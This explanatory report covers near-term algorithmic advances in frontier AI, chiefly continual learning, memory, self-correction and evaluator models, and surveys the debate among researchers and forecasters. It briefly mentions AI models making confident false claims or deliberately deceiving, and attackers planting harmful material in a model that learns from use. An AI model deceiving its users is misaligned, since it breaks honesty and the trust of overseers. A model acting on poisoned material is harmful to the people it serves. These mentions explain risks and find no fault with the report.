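# Near-term algorithmic advances that could change what frontier AI models can do

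## How today's models remember and learn, and the four advances experts expect

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, such as GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and the Claude models from Anthropic. They write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long series of office tasks, but they have weaknesses that a competent new employee would not. A released model gains no lasting skill from the work it does, and it can build a day's work on a mistake it made in the first hour. Many researchers expect algorithmic advances to reduce such weaknesses. An algorithmic advance improves a model's results without more computing power, by changing how developers build, train or run the model. "Near-term" means roughly one to three years from late 2026, so these advances could reach released models between late 2027 and late 2029.

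### From training to release

A large language model is a neural network, which is made of connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects another. *Teaching AI to learn*, an introduction to the subject from the news outlet Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them until the network produces useful output.

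In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives enormous quantities of text cut into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Pretraining changes the weights to lower the average of −log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where θ is the weights and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a text. This quantity is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. By the end, the weights hold grammar, facts and habits of reasoning, all spread across the same numbers.

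Later stages make the model better at tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model practises on problems whose results a program can check. To fix a bug in some code, for example, the model writes several possible repairs, and the checker runs the software's tests on each, scoring it 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences that led to the successful attempts more likely. Because nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, developers can repeat this cycle many times. They also train on people's ratings of answers, mainly to shape how the model behaves towards users.

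Then the developer releases the model and the weights stop changing. Praising or scolding the model in a chat doesn't alter its weights. Transformer points out that this protects the product, because if every reaction updated the model, malicious users could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it lose some of its original training, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

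### What happens to a correction

Suppose an accountant asks a released model on Monday to summarise first-quarter sales. The model assumes the quarter began in January. The accountant replies that the company's financial year starts in April, and the model rewrites the summary correctly.

This exchange adds the request, the faulty draft and the correction to the model's context window, which holds the text the model can take into account at once, up to a maximum number of tokens. The model computes each further token from all of that text, so it will treat April as the start of the year for the rest of the session. This is called in-context learning, in which the model adapts to information in the window while its weights stay fixed.

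When the accountant opens a new session on Tuesday, the window no longer holds Monday's conversation, and the model may well start the quarter in January again if asked the same question. Whether it does depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes and instructions. Many chat products have a memory feature that would have saved a line such as "financial year starts in April" to a database on Monday and would copy it into the window on Tuesday. The model then reads the line much as it would read an attached file. An accountant at another firm who has no such note still gets a quarter that starts in January, whether or not the first accountant's note was saved.

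Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues express the distinction as a formula in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. A system's answer to an input x, after turn t of session s, comes from a probability distribution p(· | zₛ,ₜ, x), where z is the system's internal state. In a fully frozen system, z never changes, so the same question always draws on the same distribution of answers. With in-context learning, z builds up over the turns of a session and resets at the end. An external store carries part of z into later sessions. If the weights change in response to experience, the change can last without stored notes, but Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this as an area of active research, whereas context and memory features are already in wide use. They exclude new versions released by a developer and one-off retraining ordered by a user, because the system doesn't adapt continuously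 and on its own in either case.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey mostly about robots, suggests a way to find where an improvement is stored: clear the context, remove the stored records or restore the old weights, and then test again. If someone deletes the accountant's note and January comes back, the improvement was in the note.

A saved note is a weak form of learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes external memory as easy to write and easy for people to inspect, but a note helps only if the software retrieves it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls for retention, adaptation and transfer before anyone claims that a system learns continually. For the accountant, retention would mean that the correction still holds after fifty unrelated sessions. Adaptation would mean dropping it when the company moves the start of its year to January. Transfer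 is a harder test, because the model should apply the April start to a tax forecast that nobody mentioned on Monday, and ideally begin asking new clients when their year starts.

### What counts as an algorithmic advance

A model's results can improve for several reasons, depending on what the developer changed. Training the same design on the same text with ten times the computing power counts as more compute. Adding a large collection of worked tax returns to the training text counts as more data. Giving the finished model a calculator and a folder for notes counts as a better scaffold. Low-rank adaptation is an algorithmic advance. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so a developer can adapt a model without retraining all of it. Each added set takes up about as much memory as one short phone video, according to Transformer.

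Real improvements usually mix these categories. A folder for notes is part of the scaffold, but a training method that makes the model better at choosing what to write there is an algorithmic advance. A user sees only that the product's memory has improved. Similarly, RLVR was a new training method, and developers then put a great deal of compute into it.

Even access to a developer's internal data does not fully separate the causes of faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. It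 attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own development work, but called that figure very uncertain. AI can speed up work on both algorithms and data, so the estimate does not show how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms. Outsiders cannot work this out either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

### The four advances

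Today's models are strong in some abilities and weak in others that look easier. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including memory, calls this profile "jagged". The four expected advances concern these weaknesses. The UK government listed two of them, memory and self-correction, among the missing capabilities in 2023.

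Long-context memory is the ability to keep and use information over very long tasks. Transformer reports that several models now have context windows of one to two million tokens, but a project of several weeks can produce more text than that. The scaffold must then shorten the earlier material (called compaction) or move it into notes, and either step can lose a detail that matters later. A model with reliable long-context memory would still follow a first-week decision in the sixth week and have access to the reason for it.

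Self-correction is a model's ability to find and fix errors in its own work. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 (as reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw, 2026) states that leading systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A model that could do this reliably would detect that a total does not match, trace the error to one wrong row and redo everything that depended on that row.

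An evaluator model judges another model's work, in training or in use. RLVR needs a result that a program can check. A program can't check a business strategy or a choice of research topic, so training on such work lacks a dependable signal. A good evaluator would provide that signal by grading the work itself, and could also stop poor work before it reached a user.

Learning from deployment would let a model's weights change with what it experiences in use. Today the accountant's correction is saved only as text, which must be put back in the model's context to have any effect. A model that learned from deployment would become more skilled from hundreds of such corrections. It would be better at the job after six months than on its first day, without becoming worse at anything else.

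### The UK study of limitations

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, tried to list what current systems lacked. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues asked what separated the systems of September 2025 from AI that could automate most cognitive labour, for which they used the shorthand AGI (artificial general intelligence). They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with AISI's Research Unit. AISI published a summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, on 23 October 2025.

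AISI mostly interviewed people who believe that further scaling of language models will be enough to produce AGI, because it wanted to examine relatively near-term barriers. It warned that the report does not represent the full range of opinion. These experts are less likely to name an obstacle that only a new kind of model could remove, so the list may be too short. Even so, some of them thought AGI impossible without continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills without losing old ones. Heitmann and colleagues credit much of the progress so far to larger computing resources and leave open how much of the remaining progress will need new research ideas.

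The report counts eight limitations, and the summary has six headings. The table sets the headings beside the advances that bear on them.

| AISI's heading | What systems did poorly in 2025 | Advance that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Work whose results appear late or depend on taste | Evaluator models |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Staying on track for hours, days or weeks | Long-context memory, self-correction |
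| Complex environments | Coping with other people, obstacles and competing priorities | Learning from deployment, in part |
| Reliability | Avoiding false statements and confident errors | Self-correction, evaluator models |
| Adaptability | Learning on the job | Long-context memory, learning from deployment |
| Original insight | Producing new ideas of scientific value | None directly |

Small errors compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one unrepaired error spoils the result, it finishes 100 steps correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it also caught and repaired nine errors in ten, the probability would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows why better self-correction could let models finish longer tasks. It would not prevent every false statement. AISI notes that some may come from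 training that rewards confident claims, or even from deliberate deception, and in those cases the model may already be able to correct itself.

Some of AISI's statements about capability are now out of date. The summary said humans had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but that this could change soon. It cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, they would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. The International AI Safety Report was still using the seven-month figure in February 2026, when the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* gave the report's projection that AI systems would complete tasks lasting several days by 2030.

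METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings, so if the pace held, models could complete month-long tasks around the middle of 2027.

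AISI's claims about hard-to-verify tasks have held up much better. METR's update also included work that calls for judgment, and models did poorly on it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a direct reason for concern about evaluator models, because they would have to do similar work.

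What the week-long figure means for ordinary work is also disputed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such measurements with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models manage far shorter tasks in that work. He writes that the length of task models can complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks selecting clear-cut tasks that a machine can score. If he is right, AISI's remarks on complex environments are less out of date than its remarks on long tasks.

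On adaptability, AISI proposed watching for models that adjust their own weights outside laboratory demonstrations. The newest example is still a laboratory result. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a mid-sized open model edited its own weights and improved by at most 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

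## The case that existing methods will supply the missing abilities

Many people who follow AI closely think a model can learn on the job without changing its weights. They expect larger context windows, better notes and more reinforcement learning to be enough. Much of the field already works this way. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers largely frame continual learning as a problem of managing context.

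### The argument

The argument starts from the undisputed fact that models learn within a session, as the accountant's model did. They learn far more slowly in training. Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with the argument but states it well in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from his Dwarkesh Podcast. He says models get about a millionth as much from each training example as people do. Optimists reply, in his account, that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A user cares how fast the model learns within a session, and that has been improving.

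The next step is to make the session last as long as the job. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, and a model might get the equivalent experience in its context window. If a person reads and thinks through 40,000 tokens a day, six months comes to about 7 million tokens, several times what the largest windows hold. Notes and retrieval narrow the gap, because the model needs only the material relevant to its current task.

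A model can hold text in its context without using it well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues for notes but says they don't work that well yet, and suggests that current models may be bad at writing and reading them. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and then express that in very few tokens.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could teach this. A developer could split a job in two, have the model write notes at the end of the first half, and start the second half with only those notes in the context window. If only success in the second half earns a reward, training will favour notes that contribute to it, such as a line about the April start, over irrelevant ones, such as a line about the accountant's holiday plans.

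### Why frequent new models matter

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, extended this argument in *AI #155* (February 2026). Developers release a better model every few months, so a company that had trained its own experience into the old model's weights would have to repeat the work on the new one or keep using the old one. If the company kept that experience in notes instead, the new model could read them immediately.

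Suppose customised weights are worth g a month to the company, take d months to prepare, and stay current until the next release, T months after the last. Each round then brings in g(T − d), minus the cost of training. If preparation takes one month, the company gets three months of benefit when releases are four months apart, but only one month when they are two months apart.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the same point using notes. It considers a model with a million-token window, whose tasks each use about 500,000 tokens and produce about 1,000 tokens of new notes. The other half of the window can hold the notes from 500 tasks, or 50 days' work at ten tasks a day, and by then the next model is not far off. The essay acknowledges that the notes give the model information, while real gains in intelligence arrive only with the next generation.

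Changing the weights also carries risks that notes reduce. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that if models learned from whatever they encountered in use, an attacker could plant harmful material widely, and the attack could succeed much later, once an affected model had gained access to payments. Someone can plant a bad note too, but people can read notes and delete them.

One weakness of the argument is d. If a company could save its records and retrain each new model on them overnight, at little cost, frequent releases would barely reduce the value of weight updates. New releases also leave information out. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, so its weights lacked most of the preceding year, and a company's private records may never get into any release. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a developer that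 trains a new release every month on successful sessions from its coding tool. The essay grants that this might produce very powerful coding agents, but does not accept it as continual learning.

### Notes and written skills

People who accept this argument disagree about how much existing methods can do. Mowshowitz, who makes the plainest claim, expects developers to solve continual learning "primarily via skills and context". In February 2026, he expected this to be clear within the year. A skill here is a file of instructions that a model opens when a task requires it. Models can write these files themselves.

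Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, changed his mind the same month after using Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. When he gave Opus 4.6 a complex project, it searched his machine for similar work he or his coding agents had done. For instance, it might report that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step in an unrelated project two months earlier, and that the new plan would allow for this. Ball compared this to what a software engineer picks up over weeks and months on the job. He wrote, "No architectural tweaks, no 'breakthrough' in 'continual learning' required."

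Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar argument in August 2025 in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He wrote that language models will of course learn continually, though not in the way humans do. "The path to continual learning is more context and more horsepower," he wrote, and he expected the results to start looking magical within 18 months. He called the problem a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that researchers can't leave it alone. He also thinks that someone will eventually solve continual learning properly and that a new type of AI will come out of it, but he doesn't think the current path depends on that.

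The AI researcher Daniel Paleka sees no need for further training in this approach. The model has a long context and reads a file of all useful feedback at the start of each session. When a section of that file grows long, it is turned into a skill. The accountant's April correction would go into the file, and after a year of tax questions, the tax section would become a skill that the model opened only for tax work.

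Most of the evidence for this version consists of users' impressions, and those quoted in Mowshowitz's post are mixed. The writer Jason Crawford said that letting Anthropic's Claude Code write its own skills is "not far from having a highly trainable employee", but he had also seen it ignore skills that applied. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, said that attempts at "faking" continual learning work better than expected, so the real thing would move the frontier of AI ability very quickly. Mowshowitz objects to the word "faking" in *AI #155* because he thinks that if it works, it *is* continual learning. Yet he agrees that learning in the weights, properly done, would be a "big unlock", so he too thinks notes leave something out.

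*In-context learning presupposes context engineering* raises the more practical objection that a context window helps only if it contains the right text, which someone or something has to identify, find and load before the model reads anything. Ball's example partly answers this, because Opus 4.6 did the searching itself, but the old code was already on his machine. Some knowledge, such as a sales manager's sense of which clients are bluffing, is probably not in any file.

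### Context as a temporary change of weights

Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, holds a position between the two camps. He wrote in February 2026 that "In-context learning is (almost) all you need," with the "almost" because he expects a later stage in which the weights change.

Hammond starts with the KV cache, a kind of working memory. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and their attention layers store two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token they read. To process a later token, the model compares it with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. The trained weights don't change, but Hammond argues that the cache makes the model behave as if they had.

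A short calculation shows how this can be so. Let a be the output of an attention layer for a question on its own, and a′ its output for the same question with the accountant's correction in the window. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, so the correction turns Wa into Wa′. Now take the correction out of the window and add this matrix to W instead:

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

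Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′. At this layer, changing the weights by ΔW therefore gives exactly the same output as applying the correction. Researchers first proved a result of this kind for a simplified transformer block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every position in the text, to later blocks and to more realistic designs.

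However, a developer cannot save ΔW and reuse it for other questions, because it contains a, which depends on the question. Hammond therefore expects developers to train a second network that converts a session's cache into one small, lasting change to the weights. The next session would begin with an empty cache and a slightly different model, which the developer could test against the old one.

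One reason to want this conversion is the size of the cache. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes with every token, according to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, so the six months of work above would take more than two terabytes. Hammond himself is unsure that the conversion is worth the trouble. He writes that it may not add much to in-context learning while companies keep releasing smarter models every few months, and that fixed weights avoid the privacy problems of a model that permanently remembers its users' data.

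### Training that carries over to everything else

According to Patel, the leading developers are making a bigger bet by training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments. An environment is a practice setting, such as a software project with a missing feature, that a developer can copy and restart at will. The developers hope that a model trained this way will acquire general problem-solving skills and be able to work on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

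If the bet is right, the other missing abilities will follow. A model that has to finish long tasks to earn its reward must notice and fix its mistakes, so self-correction would improve without a separate method. Learning a new job from the contents of the context window would be another general skill that improves in the same way. Optimists can also cite a precedent in language processing, where researchers once regarded many problems as fundamental and more computing power solved most of them.

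There is little evidence on how far the training carries over to tasks it didn't cover. According to a summary of his February 2026 interview on the website Stellar Moments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that reinforcement learning improves results log-linearly, as pretraining does, and that this holds well beyond mathematics contests. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in training improves results by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the method works on many kinds of task, but weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody built a training environment.

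Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed those tasks with Patel in September 2026 in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice and that a lasting failure to generalise is unlikely, but he gave no figures in that answer.

Developers' spending can support either side. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel observes that they put a lot of effort into building in particular skills, such as browser use, and infers that they expect models to keep generalising poorly. He also gives the obvious reply that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having each copy of the model learn it again for each customer. That reply seems right for browser use, but much less so for the habits of one company.

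### What Anthropic's leaders have predicted

Amodei's position on continual learning has shifted. In the summer of 2025 he said Anthropic had "some evidence" that it was another problem "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer, which dates the remark to August, reports that it left people wondering whether Anthropic knew something other researchers didn't. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview of 13 February 2026, he suggested that the problem might not need solving. According to the summary on Stellar Moments, he reasoned that generalisation from pretraining and reinforcement learning, together with context windows of a million tokens, may already be enough.

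Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, said in December 2025 that continual learning would probably get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He did not say how. He might count good note-taking as a solution, or merging caches into the weights, or a method that Anthropic has not published. This makes his prediction hard to score, and it lends little support to any one version of the view that existing methods will be enough.

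Both men also have a commercial stake in the answer. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that a company whose forecast of AI growth is off by just a year can go bankrupt. That risk gives him a strong private reason to get the timing right, but he still has a public reason to sound confident, since Anthropic depends on investors and customers who expect rapid progress. Mowshowitz, Ball and Lambert don't work for Anthropic, but they also don't see its unpublished results.

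### What would count against the view

Mowshowitz's claim is the easiest to test, because he put a date on it. A fair test would follow one model in one job for six months while its notes build up. If the notes help for the first few weeks and then stop helping, while a person in the same job keeps improving, then the model is gaining facts from them but not skill. Patel expects something like this, writing in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if all they can do is write files from one session to the next. If newer models still don't use skills that plainly apply, which was Crawford's complaint, then reinforcement learning is not teaching them to draw on what they have kept.

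Hammond's plan would be in trouble if the converted weights lost much of what the cache had held, or damaged older abilities.

AI's use of ordinary computer programs is a revealing case for the developers' bet. A checker can easily tell whether an order went through, yet Patel notes that progress has been much slower than in coding. He attributes this partly to models having fewer chances to practice. A thousand copies of a model can work on the same software project at once, but Amazon would block a thousand copies trying the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, and he thinks computer use may improve a lot once AI can build them well. If it improves only on programs that someone has imitated, that would count against the bet, because nobody can build a replayable copy of a court case or an election.

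Amodei's explanation of why models get worse in long contexts points in the same direction. He told Patel that the cause may be training at a short context length and then serving at a long one. Patel takes this as a hint that skill on short tasks does not automatically extend to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it. Millidge described the larger failure, in which models excel at whatever people put into a benchmark but still fall short in real work. The poor results on judgment tasks in METR's November update fit that description, but they show only one point in time. If existing methods will supply the missing abilities, such gaps should shrink with each release.

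The argument from frequent new models would weaken if releases slowed down, or if companies began turning down new models because their customised old ones worked better. The most damaging evidence against the claim that notes are enough would be a released model that learned by updating its weights and pulled steadily ahead of rivals with good notes in jobs that last for months.

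## The case that models need a new way to learn

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, accepts that RLVR works well where a model can practise. But in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that much valuable work allows no such practice. To learn that work, he said, a model would have to learn from a few real experiences, as people do, and keep what it learned in its weights.

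### Checkable tasks and repeatable tasks

Patel argues that a model can learn a task through RLVR only if the task is repeatable ("grindable") as well as checkable. A developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel on a simulator that starts from the same state every time. A software project with a failing test meets both conditions, whereas an Amazon checkout is easy to check but hard to repeat.

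The arithmetic of a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why repetition matters. The model makes n attempts at one task, and attempt i earns the score rᵢ. Training then compares each score with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

(The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores.) Training makes the token sequences in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If 1,000 copies of a model try to fix the same bug and 30 succeed, each success gets A = 0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. All the copies started from the same place, so whatever the 30 did differently probably explains their success. With a single attempt, the average equals the score, so A is zero and the weights don't change. Other methods compare an attempt's score with a prediction learned from earlier attempts, but learning to predict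 well takes many similar attempts.

Anyone can check who won an election, but it's hard to learn from the result which decisions helped. Each election happens only once, and the result comes months after the decisions that led to it and has many other causes. Suppose one decision raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 1,600 elections with that decision and 1,600 without it to tell the effect from luck. Patel says the same problem applies to building a business, winning court cases and trading profitably. Reinforcement learning researchers already know it as an open problem, and Patel doesn't claim to have discovered it.

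Developers hope that general skill will make up for the missing practice. If they are right, Patel writes, a model dropped into Texas politics in 1948 could advise Lyndon Johnson on winning his Senate seat better than Johnson could judge for himself. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and his examples don't settle it. Elon Musk built SpaceX by bringing general skills and learning the rest as he went, not by first founding a thousand rocket companies, and developers want a model to do roughly the same. The examples show that nobody can train a model directly on such work. Whether a model could learn it on the job depends on how much it can learn from little data.

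### How much data a model needs

Researchers call this sample efficiency. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, though at the low end of his range, 10 trillion tokens, it is 50,000-fold.

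Critics object that evolution gave people a head start. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a frontier model's terabytes of weights. Evolution may have found a good learning method, but each person still has to do the learning. A head start from evolution also doesn't explain why a model needs so much data for each further skill after pretraining, when an educated adult can learn another programming language without a large team of expert teachers.

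Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel accepts that this could raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but he points out that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent without much of that input.

Perhaps larger models would close the gap, since they learn more from each token. Patel tests this with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla research of 2022, which predicts a model's average error in pretraining, L, from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

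L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Adding weights shrinks only the middle term. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute optimally between weights and tokens, the middle term equals β/α times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so it could reach the same error with fewer tokens, by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10.

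This is a good argument against relying on size alone. It has little bearing on better training methods, because the law describes pretraining with one particular recipe. It also doesn't cover in-context learning, which Patel agrees lets models learn from a few examples.

He doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and credits most of the progress to more and better data. As evidence, he cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't copy training tricks that way. However, in a December 2025 essay he suggested that staff moving between companies, rumours and reverse engineering may also help rivals catch up, which weakens this inference.

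### Why the learning has to reach the weights

If models already learn quickly within a session, developers could try to make the session last indefinitely. Patel thinks this would store too much and compress too little. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per training token. That is about 35 million times less than each token in a session takes up in the model's cache. Patel believes this kind of compression helps a learner form general rules. In his view, people get better at a job by drawing a few lessons from each day, not by keeping a transcript of it.

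Patel illustrates the limits of notes with a saxophone class. One student tries the instrument for the first time, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries. Patel argued again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that no set of notes would let the next student play well at the first attempt, however many students took part. The comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words. But a model that already writes good software may need only a sentence to learn a company's coding rules.

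*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues for changing the weights, because doing so could form new ideas, while in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has. The essay compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form lasting new memories.

Patel also thinks developers are wasting their best data. He estimates that 30–50% of a developer's compute goes to running models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet a model encounters a company's real problems, and makes the mistakes that matter there, only when it is in use. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

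Weight updates need far more examples than in-context learning, so products that learn this way have had to train the model on one task with data from all their users. Cursor's code-completion model, for example, learns from more than 400 million requests a day to predict which edits users will accept. A single accountant produces far less data, and what she teaches the model may be useful only at her firm. Patel therefore sees continual learning and sample efficiency as closely connected problems. He lists several possible methods for turning one session into a small change to the weights, and no longer thinks the design of the network is the main obstacle.

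Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with much of this diagnosis. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem very fundamental.

### Skills taught in advance

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel treated developers' spending on building skills into models, such as using Excel, as evidence about when AGI will arrive. He wrote that this "pre-baking" is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could pick up the tools as new employees do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

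Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. At a dinner, an AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and would need its own training data, and the next small task would need another set. The work might never be worth the cost. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job.

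Beren Millidge had made a similar comparison with the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to help turn their reasoning into code. Now developers pay doctors and scientists to write out examples of their reasoning, and models learn to imitate them. This made Millidge expect AGI slightly later. But by September 2026 he thought models were unlikely to keep failing to generalise, as his remarks to Patel on reinforcement learning show.

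Patel's either/or leaves out a commercial reason for teaching models skills in advance. A developer that expects models to learn on the job in 2029 can still earn money from Excel skills until then. The spending is evidence that developers don't expect such learning within months, but it is weaker evidence that they don't expect it within a few years.

Patel now gives training on checkable tasks a larger role. In December he wrote that such training would be "doomed" if a human-like learner were close. By June he was describing it as the step that makes a model competent enough to deploy, so that it can begin to learn from experience.

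### A breakthrough or a different kind of system

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) try to estimate how large the missing advance is. They sort advances into three sizes: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" such as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift such as the transformer. On the ten-part test from *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja helped write, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

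Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering can probably fill the other gaps. They write that long context windows can give "a false impression of long-term memory" but are impractical over weeks or months. A real solution might need lasting changes to the model's weights, and they expect it to take a standard breakthrough rather than a new paradigm.

The test gives each of the ten abilities equal weight, so a model with no long-term memory can't score above 90%. Khoja's own forecast, a 50% chance of a released model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, therefore assumes that the breakthrough will happen. There is little evidence about how big a breakthrough is needed. Khoja and Hiscott mainly cite the attention that leading companies give the problem and Dario Amodei's remark that ideas close to existing ones might solve it. The blog post *Continual Learning*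 draws the opposite conclusion from the same score of zero, arguing that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while this ability is missing. The scores for long-term memory show no trend that a forecast could extend.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes a stronger claim. He estimates that about 90% of the human brain learns from scratch during life, while the other 10% has built-in drives, such as curiosity, that guide the learning. An AI built this way would keep learning in use the same way it had from the start, as a person does, with no separate training phase before release. Byrnes thinks it more than 50% likely that someone will build such a system. His account of the brain is disputed, and it is unclear how many neuroscientists share it.

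Byrnes also argues that imitating human text can't teach a model to learn continually. In his view, a model reading its context can only choose among explanations it can already represent, and some of what a person discovers over years of study lies far outside that set, so a larger context window wouldn't help. One critic replied that current models also train by reinforcement learning, and Byrnes admitted that he had mixed up a couple of separate claims. He also left open whether ordinary training code, run in a loop around a language model, could learn continually. If it could, the case for a completely different system would be much weaker.

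Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, has raised a different objection to large language models, arguing that they may need more fundamental advances to understand how the physical world behaves. Meta's IntPhys 2 benchmark tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models did only slightly better than chance on it, but expected ordinary engineering to improve the results. Progress on this problem wouldn't necessarily bring continual learning, because a model could understand how objects fall and still forget everything its users taught it.

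In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but won't be a language model. Alexander argues that AGI need not be distant even if LeCun is right. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Since the transformer is nine years old, the rule gives a 25% chance of another advance of that size within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, it gives a 25% chance within about five years.

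Alexander's calculation is a useful reply to people who take "needs a new paradigm" to mean "many decades away". But it estimates when *some* large advance will arrive, which might not be one that gives models the ability they lack.

### A difference of degree

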